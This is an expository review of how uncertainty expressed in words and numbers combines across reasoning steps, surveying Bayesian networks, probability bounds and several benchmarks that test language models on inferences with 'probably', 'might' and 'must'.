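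Bayesian networks, which Heckerman calls belief networks, avoid these errors by representing the dependencies. Their builder draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and specifies how probable each event is given its direct causes. A program then calculates the other probabilities. Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake are independent, that each has a probability of 0.01, and that the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. The results are:

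| What Holmes knows | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01 |
| There was an earthquake | 0.01 |
| The alarm rang | about 0.50 |
| The alarm rang and there was an earthquake | 0.01 |

A network also lets doctors estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which they find easier than estimating how strongly a symptom points to a disease. Shortliffe and Heckerman later concluded in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that networks overcome many of the older method's limitations.

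Researchers now use similar calculations to check the reasoning of language models. The method in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) goes through a chain of thought many times. On each pass, it keeps or drops each starting claim at random according to its probability. It then adds each later claim with a probability equal to the support it gets from the claims already kept. A step's score is its average support over all the passes. For a chain with ten steps, about 300 passes estimate every score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

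If the ten vaccine premises were the starting claims, the conclusion would score about 0.60, because the method treats starting claims as independent. Each pass either includes or excludes a premise throughout, so the method counts doubt about that premise only once, even if several later steps use it. The method was especially good at finding errors in very long artificial chains, but on one of the other benchmarks, asking a model to judge the whole chain worked slightly better.

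### How many steps "probably" survives

A reasoner that expresses certainty only in words can't multiply probabilities. If "probably" means no more than "above 0.5", a conclusion is guaranteed to be probable only if it depends on no more than one such premise. If two statements each have a probability of 0.51, the probability that both are true can be as low as 0.02, and is about 0.26 if they are independent.

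More steps are possible if the words stand for higher probabilities. In the surveys of ordinary usage, the typical value was 70% or 75% for "probable" and 95% for "almost certain". The table gives the largest number of needed premises for which the conclusion still has a probability above 0.5:

| Probability of each premise | With no assumption about dependence | If the premises are independent |
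|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 68 |

The last column also applies to a chain of probable conditionals, if the first premise and each conditional count as one step each. So "probably" lasts for one or two uncertain steps, while "almost certainly" can weaken to "probably" over about ten. These counts are only as reliable as the probabilities people assign to the words, which vary from person to person.

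If two statements each have a probability above 0.5, the probability that both are true may be lower than 0.5. But it is at least possible for both to be true, because their probabilities add up to more than 1. With three statements, even this can fail. In a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner, each ticket will probably lose, but they can't all lose. If two statements are merely possible, they may not be possible together, just as a coin may land heads and may land tails but can't do both on the same toss.

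An argument can have several steps but only one uncertain premise. Suppose a patient probably has pneumonia, and anyone with pneumonia certainly needs a follow-up visit and a chest X-ray. The patient then probably needs both, with the same probability as having pneumonia, because only the diagnosis is in doubt. If that probability is 0.7, multiplying 0.7 for the visit by 0.7 for the X-ray gives 0.49, which is too low because it counts the same doubt twice.

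### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on where the uncertainty comes from:

- Multiplication suits frequencies when there is good reason to think that the events are independent, as with separate machines.
- Adams's bound suits probabilities when nobody knows how the premises depend on each other, and a wrong conclusion would be costly.
- The weakest-link rule suits rankings of how reliable or plausible the premises are. It also suits probabilities if one doubt is much larger than the rest or if all the premises would fail together.
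- A Bayesian network suits evidence with common causes or shared sources, if someone can supply the necessary probabilities.

Certainty factors are hard to recommend for new systems, although their formula for combining support is sound when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

Each of these rules requires information that a single word or score doesn't contain. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propagating uncertainty from estimating, calibrating or communicating it. The paper focuses on what happens when one part of a system passes a signal of uncertainty to another, where the signal may take on a different meaning. If a component drops the signal, people who review the output later can't recover it. A program that passes on only "probably" also loses the information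 about whether two conclusions depend on the same doubtful premise.

We can therefore judge how a language model hedges its conclusions without always requiring an exact number. If a conclusion follows from one hedged premise through steps that are certain, the model should keep the hedge unless other evidence bears on the conclusion. If the conclusion needs several hedged premises, the model should generally express less certainty, and it should multiply probabilities only when the text gives them and a reason to treat them as independent. It should express more certainty than the premises warrant only if it can point to separate support. It also shouldn't add a new hedge at each step that is certain, because a reader could then dismiss a conclusion that is as well supported as the premise.

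## Whether models infer correctly from "probably", "might" and "must"

In the simplest test of reasoning with hedged statements, researchers give a model one or two premises and ask whether a conclusion follows. The questions need no arithmetic and almost no knowledge of the world. For example, "Savir might be at the party" doesn't support "Savir will probably be at the party", whoever Savir is. Yet models' scores range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, depending heavily on how the question is worded and whether the model is allowed to reason before it answers.

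### Early tests of "might" and "must"

In 2024, Holliday and colleagues gave 29 models short arguments containing "if", "might" and "must". They quoted the premises, asked whether we can infer the conclusion, and told the model to answer only yes or no. For each pattern of argument they used 20 everyday examples and 20 with invented words, such as "the flugel was zargled", so that a model couldn't rely on background knowledge about races or weddings.

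Guessing gives 50% on the patterns whose status nobody disputes. Llama 3.1 405B did best on them with 89.5%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 87.2%, while Mistral 7B scored 49.2%. Every model improved when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, two of them by more than 20 points, but the best models still made systematic mistakes.

Almost all the models, including the strongest, accepted this argument: the keys might be upstairs, and they might be downstairs, so they might be both upstairs and downstairs.

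Other verdicts contradicted each other. Take these two arguments:

- If Mary came to the wedding, Sue must have come too. It's not true that Sue must have come. So Mary didn't come.
- If Mary came to the wedding, Sue must have come too. Sue might not have come. So Mary didn't come.

By duality, "not must" and "might not" are equivalent, and the models generally agreed when asked directly. So a reasoner can consistently accept both arguments, as a defender of modus tollens might, or reject both, as Yalcin would. Many models accepted the argument with "not must" and rejected the one with "might not". Holliday and colleagues suggest that these models overgeneralized from ordinary modus tollens, since only the "not must" argument looks like it. The leading models made a similar mistake with arguments of the form "A or B, not B, so A". They often contradicted themselves even when they answered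 all the relevant questions in one conversation, and how often depended on the order of the questions.

Even the models that did best overall wrongly accepted the basketball version of McGee's argument about Reagan and Anderson when they had to answer without reasoning first. The question was whether the conclusion must be likely if the nested conditional is certain and the other premise is likely. Reasoning first made this error considerably less common, but most of the best models still made it surprisingly often.

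All these models are now several generations old, and the scores are mainly of historical interest. Holliday and colleagues also compared the models' answers with experts' published judgments and did not give the same questions to ordinary people.

### Thirteen patterns with "probably"

Hasan and colleagues extended this kind of test to "probably" in July 2026. Their benchmark has 14,320 prompts covering thirteen patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. The invalid patterns are inferring "probably" from "might", "certain" from "probably", and "probably both" from "probably A" and "probably B". They tested 29 models, from tiny open ones to Claude Opus 4.7.

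Each prompt states the premises and then asks a yes-or-no question in one of five wordings, such as "Is it true that ...?" or "Does it follow that ...?" Each wording also has a negated version, such as "Is it false that ...?", for which the benchmark reverses the correct answer. The negated versions are included because a model that always answers "Yes" to affirmative questions gets ten of the thirteen patterns right without using the premises.

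To expose such models, Hasan and colleagues calculate a competence floor:

1. They take the questions whose correct answer is "Yes", which are the valid patterns asked affirmatively and the invalid ones asked negatively, and average the model's accuracy on the two groups.
2. They do the same for the questions whose correct answer is "No".
3. The floor is the lower of the two averages.

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0%, a coin flip has one of 50%, and a perfect reasoner has one of 100%. The table shows six of the models, with the correct answer in brackets:

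| Model | Valid, affirmative (Yes) | Invalid, affirmative (No) | Valid, negated (No) | Invalid, negated (Yes) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 49.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.3% | 82.7% | 70.8% | 37.4% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 76.2% | 24.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 71.0% | 23.9% | 45.5% |
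| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 87.8% | 9.5% |

Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. The floor is useful because overall accuracy can make a model look more capable than it is. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of all questions right by answering "Yes" almost every time.

The models did best on the step from "probably" to "might", with an average accuracy of 74.3% over all wordings. They did worst on "probably both" (42.8%) and on the step from "might" to "probably" (44.7%). The people and events in the prompts affected accuracy much less. For 23 of the models, replacing the letters X and Y with names of different nationalities changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points.

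Hasan and colleagues conclude that language models generally do not make basic inferences of this kind consistently and are unsuitable for answering questions that require them. The results support this for most of the models tested, but 25 of the 29 are open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The conclusion goes too far for the strongest models. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered about 98% of the affirmative questions correctly, both when the inference was valid and when it was not.

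### What the negated questions measure

Much of the strong models' failure comes from the negated questions, and two features of those questions make the errors hard to interpret.

One wording in the benchmark is "Does it not follow that ...?" Suppose Savir is probably going to the party, and someone asks, "Does it not follow that he might be there?" Most English speakers would answer "Yes", meaning that it does follow, but the benchmark's correct answer is "No". Accuracy on this wording was 29.2%, well below chance.

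A model that gives the same answer to "Does it follow?" and "Does it not follow?" scores exactly 50% on such pairs, because the benchmark always counts one of the two answers as wrong. All nine models with a floor above 50% scored between 50% and 53% on these two wordings combined, but between 73% and 85% on "Is it true?" and "Is it false?" They probably answer "Does it not follow?" as if it were a request for agreement.

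Hasan and colleagues tested this ambiguity with matched questions. When they replaced "incorrect" with "not correct" and "invalid" with "not valid", average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

The other problem is that the benchmark treats the conclusions of invalid patterns as false, although an invalid inference can have a true conclusion. Suppose a prompt says that Savir might be at the party and asks, "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The benchmark's correct answer is "Yes", but "might" leaves open whether his presence is probable. A careful reasoner could therefore answer "No" both to this question and to "Is it true?", and the benchmark would count the first answer as an error.

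The questions "Is it valid to conclude that ...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?" avoid both problems. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on them, after rounding. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88%, Claude Opus 4.7 84% and GPT-5.4-mini 64%, so even fairly capable models make some real errors.

To defend their conclusion, Hasan and colleagues recalculated the floor using only the affirmative questions. Ten models then exceeded chance (50%), up from nine, and the most biased models stayed at the bottom. This is good evidence that the weak models' bias does not depend on negation. But the recalculation also makes the best models look much more capable, raising the floor of Gemma 4 31B from 67.5% to 97.7% and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 57.0% to 87.0%.

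Negation can cause trouble even when it isn't part of the question. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compares inferences about certainty with inferences about obligation. Its 480 single-premise problems about certainty include the inference from "It is not certain that the economy will recover quickly" to "The economy might not recover quickly". In arguments with two premises, the presence of negation affected difficulty more than validity did. Like people, the models were also influenced by whether the statements agreed with common sense. Premises such as "It is not certain that fire needs oxygen" test whether a model can follow the stated certainty when it conflicts with common sense.

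### "Probably each, so probably both"

Of the three invalid patterns, inferring that two statements are probably both true because each is probably true matters most for longer chains of reasoning, because a model that accepts it will not lower its certainty as premises accumulate. Hasan and colleagues worded the inference in two ways. In one version, two people will each probably attend the same event, and the question is whether they will probably both attend. In the other, one person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, and the question is whether that person will probably do both.

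They also tested the valid reverse inference, from "probably both" to "probably" for each person. The table shows how often models gave the correct answer to the affirmative questions:

| Model | Rejects "probably both": two people | Rejects "probably both": two activities | Accepts the reverse: first person | Accepts the reverse: second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
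| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% | 82% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 94% | 23% | 66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% | 90% | 98% |
| Average of 29 models | 52% | 39% | 85% | 89% |

GPT-5.4-mini did very well on the fallacy, but this partly reflects a tendency to say "No". It also usually rejected the valid inference that Savir will probably be at the party if both people probably will. The 23% and 66% results differed only in which of the two names the question mentioned.

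Qwen3 14B rejected the fallacy every time when the example involved two people, but almost never when it involved two activities. Hasan and colleagues treat such gaps as sensitivity to wording that doesn't affect the logic. The two versions do have the same logical form, but the activities example also draws on knowledge of the world. If the presentation takes place at the event, anyone who gives it also attends, so "Savir will probably attend and give a presentation" is exactly as probable as "Savir will probably give a presentation", and accepting it is reasonable. Two unrelated activities would make a fairer test.

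### Two patterns that are invalid as printed

Some formulas in the benchmark's list of patterns don't match the example prompts. As already noted, the formula for Chancy Modus Tollens puts "probably" on the conditional, which makes the pattern invalid. The formula for a second pattern, Conditional to Comparative, has the same fault. It runs from "probably, if A then B" to "B is at least as likely as A". A case with these probabilities refutes it:

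| | Ashwin goes | Ashwin stays home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savir goes | 48% | 32% | 80% |
| Savir stays home | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 48% | 52% | 100% |

The premise "If Savir goes, Ashwin probably goes" is true, since the probability that Ashwin goes given that Savir goes is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6. It is also true if "probably" applies to the material conditional, which is false only in the 32% of cases where Savir goes without Ashwin. But Ashwin is less likely to go than Savir, at 48% against 80%, so the Conditional to Comparative inference fails.

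The example prompts are sound because they don't hedge the conditional. "If Savir is going, then Ashwin is going" reduces the 32% to zero, so Ashwin is at least as likely to go as Savir. The reported scores are unaffected if all the prompts follow the examples. But a researcher who generated new questions from the printed formulas would mark correct answers as wrong.

Some other patterns are valid only under a particular theory of "probably", so Hasan and colleagues recalculated the results without two of them, Conditional to Comparative and the inference from "probably A" to "not probably not-A". Nine models still exceeded 50%, so disputes about these two patterns don't explain the low scores. The lack of a human baseline is a larger gap in the evidence. People might also have trouble with "Does it not follow?", and many would probably accept "probably both".

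### Numerical judgments from GPT-5

People's numerical judgments do break the rules of probability often. In a study from 2020, Americans estimated how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states and combinations of states in that year's election. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants. Each time, they told the model to answer as a person with that participant's age, gender, education and state. The result was 43,134 judgments to compare with those of the participants:

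| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% of judgments | 18.8% of judgments |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% of judgments | 18.7% of judgments |
| Average distance from 1 when adding the two candidates' chances in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

GPT-5 was much more coherent than the participants. When it did rate "A and B" too high, it almost never rated it above both A and B. Knowledge of the actual result doesn't seem to explain this, because the model made even fewer such errors about a hypothetical election in 2028.

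The almost perfect sums are less impressive than they look, because GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so if it had just given Biden a 46% chance in Ohio, it could subtract this from 100 to get Trump's. Knowing to subtract is a real ability, but it doesn't require a stable estimate. Imannezhad and colleagues did not test how the length of this memory affected the results. GPT-5 also overrated nearly one conjunction in five, so it was coherent mainly in comparison with people.

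Hasan and colleagues regard their findings as evidence against a consistent internal model of probability, but the two studies conflict less than this suggests. Hasan and colleagues did not test GPT-5, and the closest model in their set was GPT-5.4-mini. They asked for one-word verdicts on arguments, while Imannezhad and colleagues asked for numbers about real events. A model could give coherent numbers and still misjudge what follows from a sentence containing "probably", just as a person can be good at estimating odds and bad at logic exercises. GPT-5 could also reason before answering, at its default medium setting, whereas Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could and read only the first word of the answer.

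### Letting models reason first

The restriction on reasoning was severe for models designed to reason before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 7B's first word was neither "Yes" nor "No" in 61.5% of cases. Hasan and colleagues count such answers as wrong, so the model's lowest score, 0.1%, is weak evidence of how it handles "probably".

A later test of formal modal logic measured the effect of reasoning directly. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, gave models pairs of problems with identical premises and conclusions but different rules about which worlds are accessible from which. The change of rule reverses the correct answer. One problem runs as follows:

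1. In the current world, the signal is active and the alarm is sounding.
2. The proposed conclusion is that from every world accessible from here, some world is accessible in which the signal is active and the alarm is sounding.
3. If accessibility always runs in both directions, the conclusion follows, because one can return to the current world.
4. If the rules guarantee only that each world is accessible from itself and that two steps can be combined into one, the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be no way back.

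A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. Random answers score 25%, and a model that ignores the rule and gives the same answer twice scores zero. The main set of 160 pairs is balanced so that a model that looks at the rule without reading the formula scores at most 50%.

| Model and setting | Pairs with both answers correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, direct answer | 2.5% |
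| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct answer | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct answer | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct answer | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, direct answer | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, high reasoning | 88.1% |

With the same prompts, reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1%. Some of the remaining errors came from relying on a rule the problem had not stated. Claude Sonnet 5 might have scored higher if it had followed the required format more often. It gave two readable answers for only 72.5% of the pairs, and was right on 89.7% of those.

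These problems concern necessity and possibility under unfamiliar rules, and none of them contains "probably". But the step from "might" to "probably" is much simpler than tracking which worlds are accessible from which, so a model that can do the second with reasoning can very likely do the first. The low scores on Hasan and colleagues' benchmark are therefore better evidence about immediate answers than about what models can work out, and Hasan and colleagues leave longer answers to future work. Immediate answers still matter in practice, because a company that processes millions of medical notes may switch reasoning off to save money, and a model that summarizes a report may not reason about each hedge.

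### Choosing a word that fits the evidence

In all the tests described so far, the researchers supplied the hedges. A model that writes its own conclusions also has to choose the right word for the evidence. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this with 150 short stories. In one kind of story, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. The toy "must" be in the blue box if the story rules out the other two, but "may" be there if the story rules out only the red one. The model had to choose between the two words.

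Eight open models from the Qwen and Llama families scored between 51.2% and 95.3%. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right, to detect models that always favored one word. Qwen2-7B got both right for only 2.4% of the pairs, although it was right about half the time overall. Qwen2.5-72B got both right for 90.7%. Adults scored 97% to 100% on a similar task in an earlier study by Ozturk and Papafragou, but Li and colleagues did not test people on the stories they gave the models.

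The models did better when the correct word was "must" or "has to". They had only two options, so every mistake in the other stories meant choosing the word for necessity when the evidence left more than one box possible. This is the more dangerous error, because it treats a possibility as a certainty. The models are old, and the best of them scored close to humans, so newer models may rarely make this mistake in such simple stories, but real evidence seldom rules out alternatives as neatly.

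### "Believe" and "know"

Verbs such as "believe" and "know" also support different inferences. If Maria knows that the tenant left in May, then it is true, but if she only believes it, the tenant may have left in June. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked the same eight models to choose among "know", "believe" and "doubt" to describe a story in which one character moves an object without another noticing. Accuracy ranged from 36.4% to 72.8%, and the models did better on statements of fact than on statements about what a character believed. Six of the models never got all eight statements about a story right.

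Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. In one task, the models had to confirm a belief that a user had just stated. They confirmed users' false beliefs only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the false belief belonged to someone else. Suzgun and colleagues also found that models had a weak grasp of the principle that people can know only what is true.

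Nguyen and Salim offer a different explanation of the failure to confirm beliefs in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They argue that the models can do the task but confuse it with another one. Asked whether the user believes a claim, the models check whether the claim is true. Three results support this:

- In a sample of the models' chains of thought, 42.9% mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, these chains led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.
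- An instruction not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".
- An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%.

An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, found a similar rise with nine models, from 51% to 88%. A single added instruction could hardly have this effect if the models were unable to distinguish whether someone holds a belief from whether it is true. But the correct answer in this task is always "Yes", so a model that always agreed would score 100%, and the scores do not give a lower bound on the models' competence. The instruction may have helped partly by making the models more likely to agree.

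Nguyen and Salim checked for this in a separate experiment that reduced the attention models paid to the words of the claim while answering. Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed false beliefs 71% of the time, up from 59%. When asked whether the same claims were true, it still correctly answered "No" in 80% of cases, down from 83%, so the change was not simply a general shift towards "Yes". The effect was small, mixed or absent in the other nine models. A better check on the instruction would add questions whose answer is "No", such as "I believe that the tenant left in May. Do I believe that the tenant left in June?"

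The explanation also covers only part of what Suzgun and colleagues found. Confusing two tasks can explain why a model refuses to confirm a false belief, but not why it has a weak grasp of the difference between believing and knowing, which Nguyen and Salim's questions do not test. A model that treats "the doctor knows it is pneumonia" and "the doctor believes it is pneumonia" as interchangeable would miss a distinction as important as the one between "must" and "might".

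## Whether models carry stated uncertainty through several steps

If a writer mentions only an accident on the highway, a reader can infer that traffic was probably worse than usual. The writer didn't supply the "probably", so the reader has to judge how strong the inference is. Most chains of reasoning contain such inferences as well as hedged premises, and misjudging the inferences has a large effect over a whole chain. Three successive steps at 70% each guarantee a final probability of only 34%. A model that treats each step as 95% certain will arrive at 86%, even if it combines the steps correctly.

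### How strong a single step is

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models judge such steps. Its dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 everyday inferences built from 105 items of an older common-sense test, in which a model picks the more plausible of two effects. After a drought, for example, the crops may perish or the water may become contaminated. ProbCOPA separates the two effects, so people and models rate each one on its own.

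Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, using a guide that matched ranges of numbers to phrases such as "somewhat likely" (51–65). Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the same guide and rated each inference 30 times.

The pooled human ratings had three peaks, near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many ratings in between. The models' ratings had only two peaks, near the ends, with few ratings in the middle. GPT-5 showed this pattern least, but it also rarely chose values close to 50. A model's median rating was close to the human median when people found the effect very likely or very unlikely, but often far from it otherwise. A new group of people who rated 30 of the inferences gave similar medians across the whole scale, so the human judgments in the middle are not just noise.

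The models' ratings of a single inference also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than the human ratings on all 210 inferences. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not produce human levels of variation, and neither did asking the model to answer as a different person each time. But this is weak evidence of a fault, because thirty answers from one model are more like one person's answers on thirty occasions than the answers of thirty people, and a user who wants a single good estimate doesn't need them to vary.

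The lack of middle ratings is more worrying for chains of reasoning. These inferences have no correct answers, so the human median is only a reference point, but a model that avoids middle ratings will treat many open questions as nearly settled. Overlooking alternatives doesn't seem to be the cause. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the chains of thought, and 90 explicitly considered other outcomes, such as the owner of a bicycle with a flat tire taking it to a shop instead of pumping it up. In a follow-up with 30 of the inferences, raising the reasoning effort never significantly changed a model's median rating.

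### Combining hedged facts

Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, tested whether models can combine several hedges. They generated 5,000 problems from unrelated facts, such as "John went to the kitchen", and gave each fact a hedge with a known typical value from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. In the easier "one-hop" problems, the hypothesis combines these facts directly. In the "two-hop" problems, it combines combinations of them. A simplified two-hop problem could look like this:

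1. It is likely (0.70) that John went to the kitchen, almost certain (0.95) that Mary took the football, and likely (0.70) that Daniel dropped the apple.
2. Call "John went and Daniel dropped the apple" D, and "Mary took the football and Daniel dropped the apple" E.
3. How likely is it that D or E is true?

Sileo and Moens found the right answers with ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities. ProbLog treats the original facts as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which the hypothesis is true. In the example there are three:

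| John went | Mary took the football | Daniel dropped the apple | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.4655 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.0245 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.1995 |
| | | Total | 0.6895 |

The total is close to 0.70, so the correct conclusion is that "D or E" is likely. Someone who treated D and E as independent would get 0.83, which is too high because both depend on the same doubt about Daniel.

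The model has to choose between the correct phrase and a wrong one, such as "unlikely". The table shows how often people and models chose correctly:

| | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| People | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2, no training on the task | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| RoBERTa, no training on the task | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ordinary inference problems | 49.2% | 41.7% |
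| RoBERTa, trained on one-hop problems | 97.8% | 81.6% |
| RoBERTa, trained on two-hop problems | 85.0% | 91.1% |

The human scores come from two language researchers who each answered 100 questions per set. Models without special training scored mostly near chance, but training on a few thousand examples brought RoBERTa close to the human level. The skill only partly transferred to problems with a different number of hops. After training on one-hop problems, RoBERTa scored 16 points lower on two-hop problems than on new one-hop ones. It also lost 6 points when trained on two-hop problems and tested on one-hop ones, although one-hop problems are simpler.

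Both models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are of historical interest. The test would also be limited for any model, because the wrong phrase always differs from the correct probability by at least 40 points. If three independent facts are each "likely", the probability that all three are true is 0.34, which is only 36 points below "likely". The test therefore never offers "likely" as the wrong answer here, although repeating the premises' hedge is the most natural mistake.

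### Larger problems in numbers

Two datasets from 2024 use Bayesian networks with more variables. One of them, BLInD, gives every probability as a number. It was introduced in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) and describes made-up events named after colors. In a small example, the green event has a 40% chance of being true. The pink event has a 22% chance if the green event is true and an 87% chance if it is false, so its overall probability is 0.40 × 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.87 = 0.61.

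The problems have two to ten events, and every question requires information about all of them. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the true probability. Nafar and colleagues compared several ways of using GPT-4:

| What GPT-4 writes | 2 events | 5 events | 10 events | Average for 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of thought, after seeing worked examples | 78% | 25% | 7% | 29% |
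| The calculation as Python code | 100% | 58% | 7% | 48% |
| A Python simulation of the events | 100% | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| A ProbLog program | 99% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

GPT-4 had difficulty working out which probabilities to multiply and add. When Nafar and colleagues asked it only to extract the probabilities, or only to list which events depend on which, it made no mistakes at any size. Poor arithmetic wasn't the whole problem either, since accuracy still fell to 7% when Python did the arithmetic. A simulation avoids the difficulty by drawing each event at random in the right order, and the answer is the share of runs in which the event in question occurs. In ProbLog, the model only has to write down the probabilities and the question, and the solver calculates the answer.

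### The same problems in words

*QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) presents the same problems once with numbers and once with words, using published networks about subjects such as medicine, severe weather and car insurance. For example, 2% of car owners have a psychopathic attitude to risk in the numerical version, while in the verbal version there is "almost no chance" that a car owner does. Schrader and colleagues chose the phrase whose typical value in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey was closest to the number, except in 10% of cases, where they used the second-closest phrase to imitate differences between writers.

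The table gives the typical distance from the true probability (the root-mean-square error), where 0 is perfect:

| Method | Exact answers with numbers | Error with numbers | Error with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 50% | 0.9% | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with chain of thought | 37.1% | 0.326 | 0.341 |
| Mistral-7B, trained to write ProbLog | 54.5% | 0.244 | 0.319 |

Counting exact answers is a poor way to score the version with words, because one phrase can stand for several numbers and nobody can recover 2% from "almost no chance". Measured by error, both methods were only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Even a perfect reasoner would make some errors, so the models' reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap.

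Schrader and colleagues conclude that combining a language model with a solver is promising. Their results support this well for uncertainty stated in numbers, but when it was stated in words, 65.9% of the ProbLog programs failed to produce an answer, and the error measure counts each failure as a guess of 50%. The main difficulty was translating the premises. When the researchers supplied correct premises in ProbLog and Mistral had to translate only the evidence and the question, Mistral got 87.3% of the answers exactly right.

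When uncertainty was stated in numbers, the models that reasoned in prose did best on questions that run from cause to effect. They did badly on questions that run from effect to cause, and on those where one cause explains away another, as the earthquake does in the example of Holmes's alarm. The ProbLog system didn't have this weakness, because a solver applies the same method in every direction.

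### What is known about current models

Current models are much better at mathematics than GPT-4 was, and many can run code, so the steep fall in accuracy on BLInD probably no longer describes them. Several newer tests cover parts of the problem:

- Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, generate problems of many kinds with solver-checked answers, including questions about random Bayesian networks. They report that the collection was challenging for GPT-5 when it saw no worked examples.
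- Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested how seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters update their beliefs over several turns of conversation. The larger models did better, and their updates occasionally matched the correct Bayesian answer.
- *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without reasoning did not update probabilities accurately in a game of 20 Questions or in a simple artificial environment. Reasoning improved every model substantially in the game.

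None of these tests measures how a conclusion's hedge should change as hedged premises accumulate. Hasan and colleagues tested hedged words on 29 fairly recent models, but they used short arguments and switched off chain of thought wherever possible. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, followed four small models through long solutions to mathematics problems. The models' reported confidence hardly fell even when they made a mistake, but the study measured their own confidence, not the certainty of a premise.

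Nobody appears to have tested a current reasoning model on long chains of premises hedged in words. Researchers could vary the number of premises, say from two to twenty, and state whether their uncertainties are independent or have a common cause. They could then check whether the hedge on the model's conclusion falls within the range the premises allow. Current models probably handle numerical problems well when they can reason or run code. How well they handle hedged words is unclear, because BLInD contains none and QUITE's results are two years old.

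### Translating the text into a program

One way to avoid losing certainty between steps is to keep it outside the prose. A language model translates the text into a probabilistic program once, and a solver then carries out all the inferences. A "probably" can't disappear halfway through, because no one rewrites the premises after the translation. The result is only as good as that translation, though, and even two short sentences leave choices to make. Suppose the text says that the tenant probably left in May, and that if so, the landlord probably returned the deposit in June. In ProbLog this might become:

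```
0.7::left_in_may.
0.7::returned_in_june :- left_in_may.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". ProbLog calculates a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 that the landlord returned the deposit in June. But as with the spoiled vaccine, the premises leave one case open, here the tenant leaving in another month, so they allow any probability from 0.49 to 0.79. ProbLog treats a statement as false unless some fact or rule makes it true, so this program assumes that the landlord would not have returned the deposit in June in that case. The translation also replaces each "probably" with 0.7, which the writer may not have meant.

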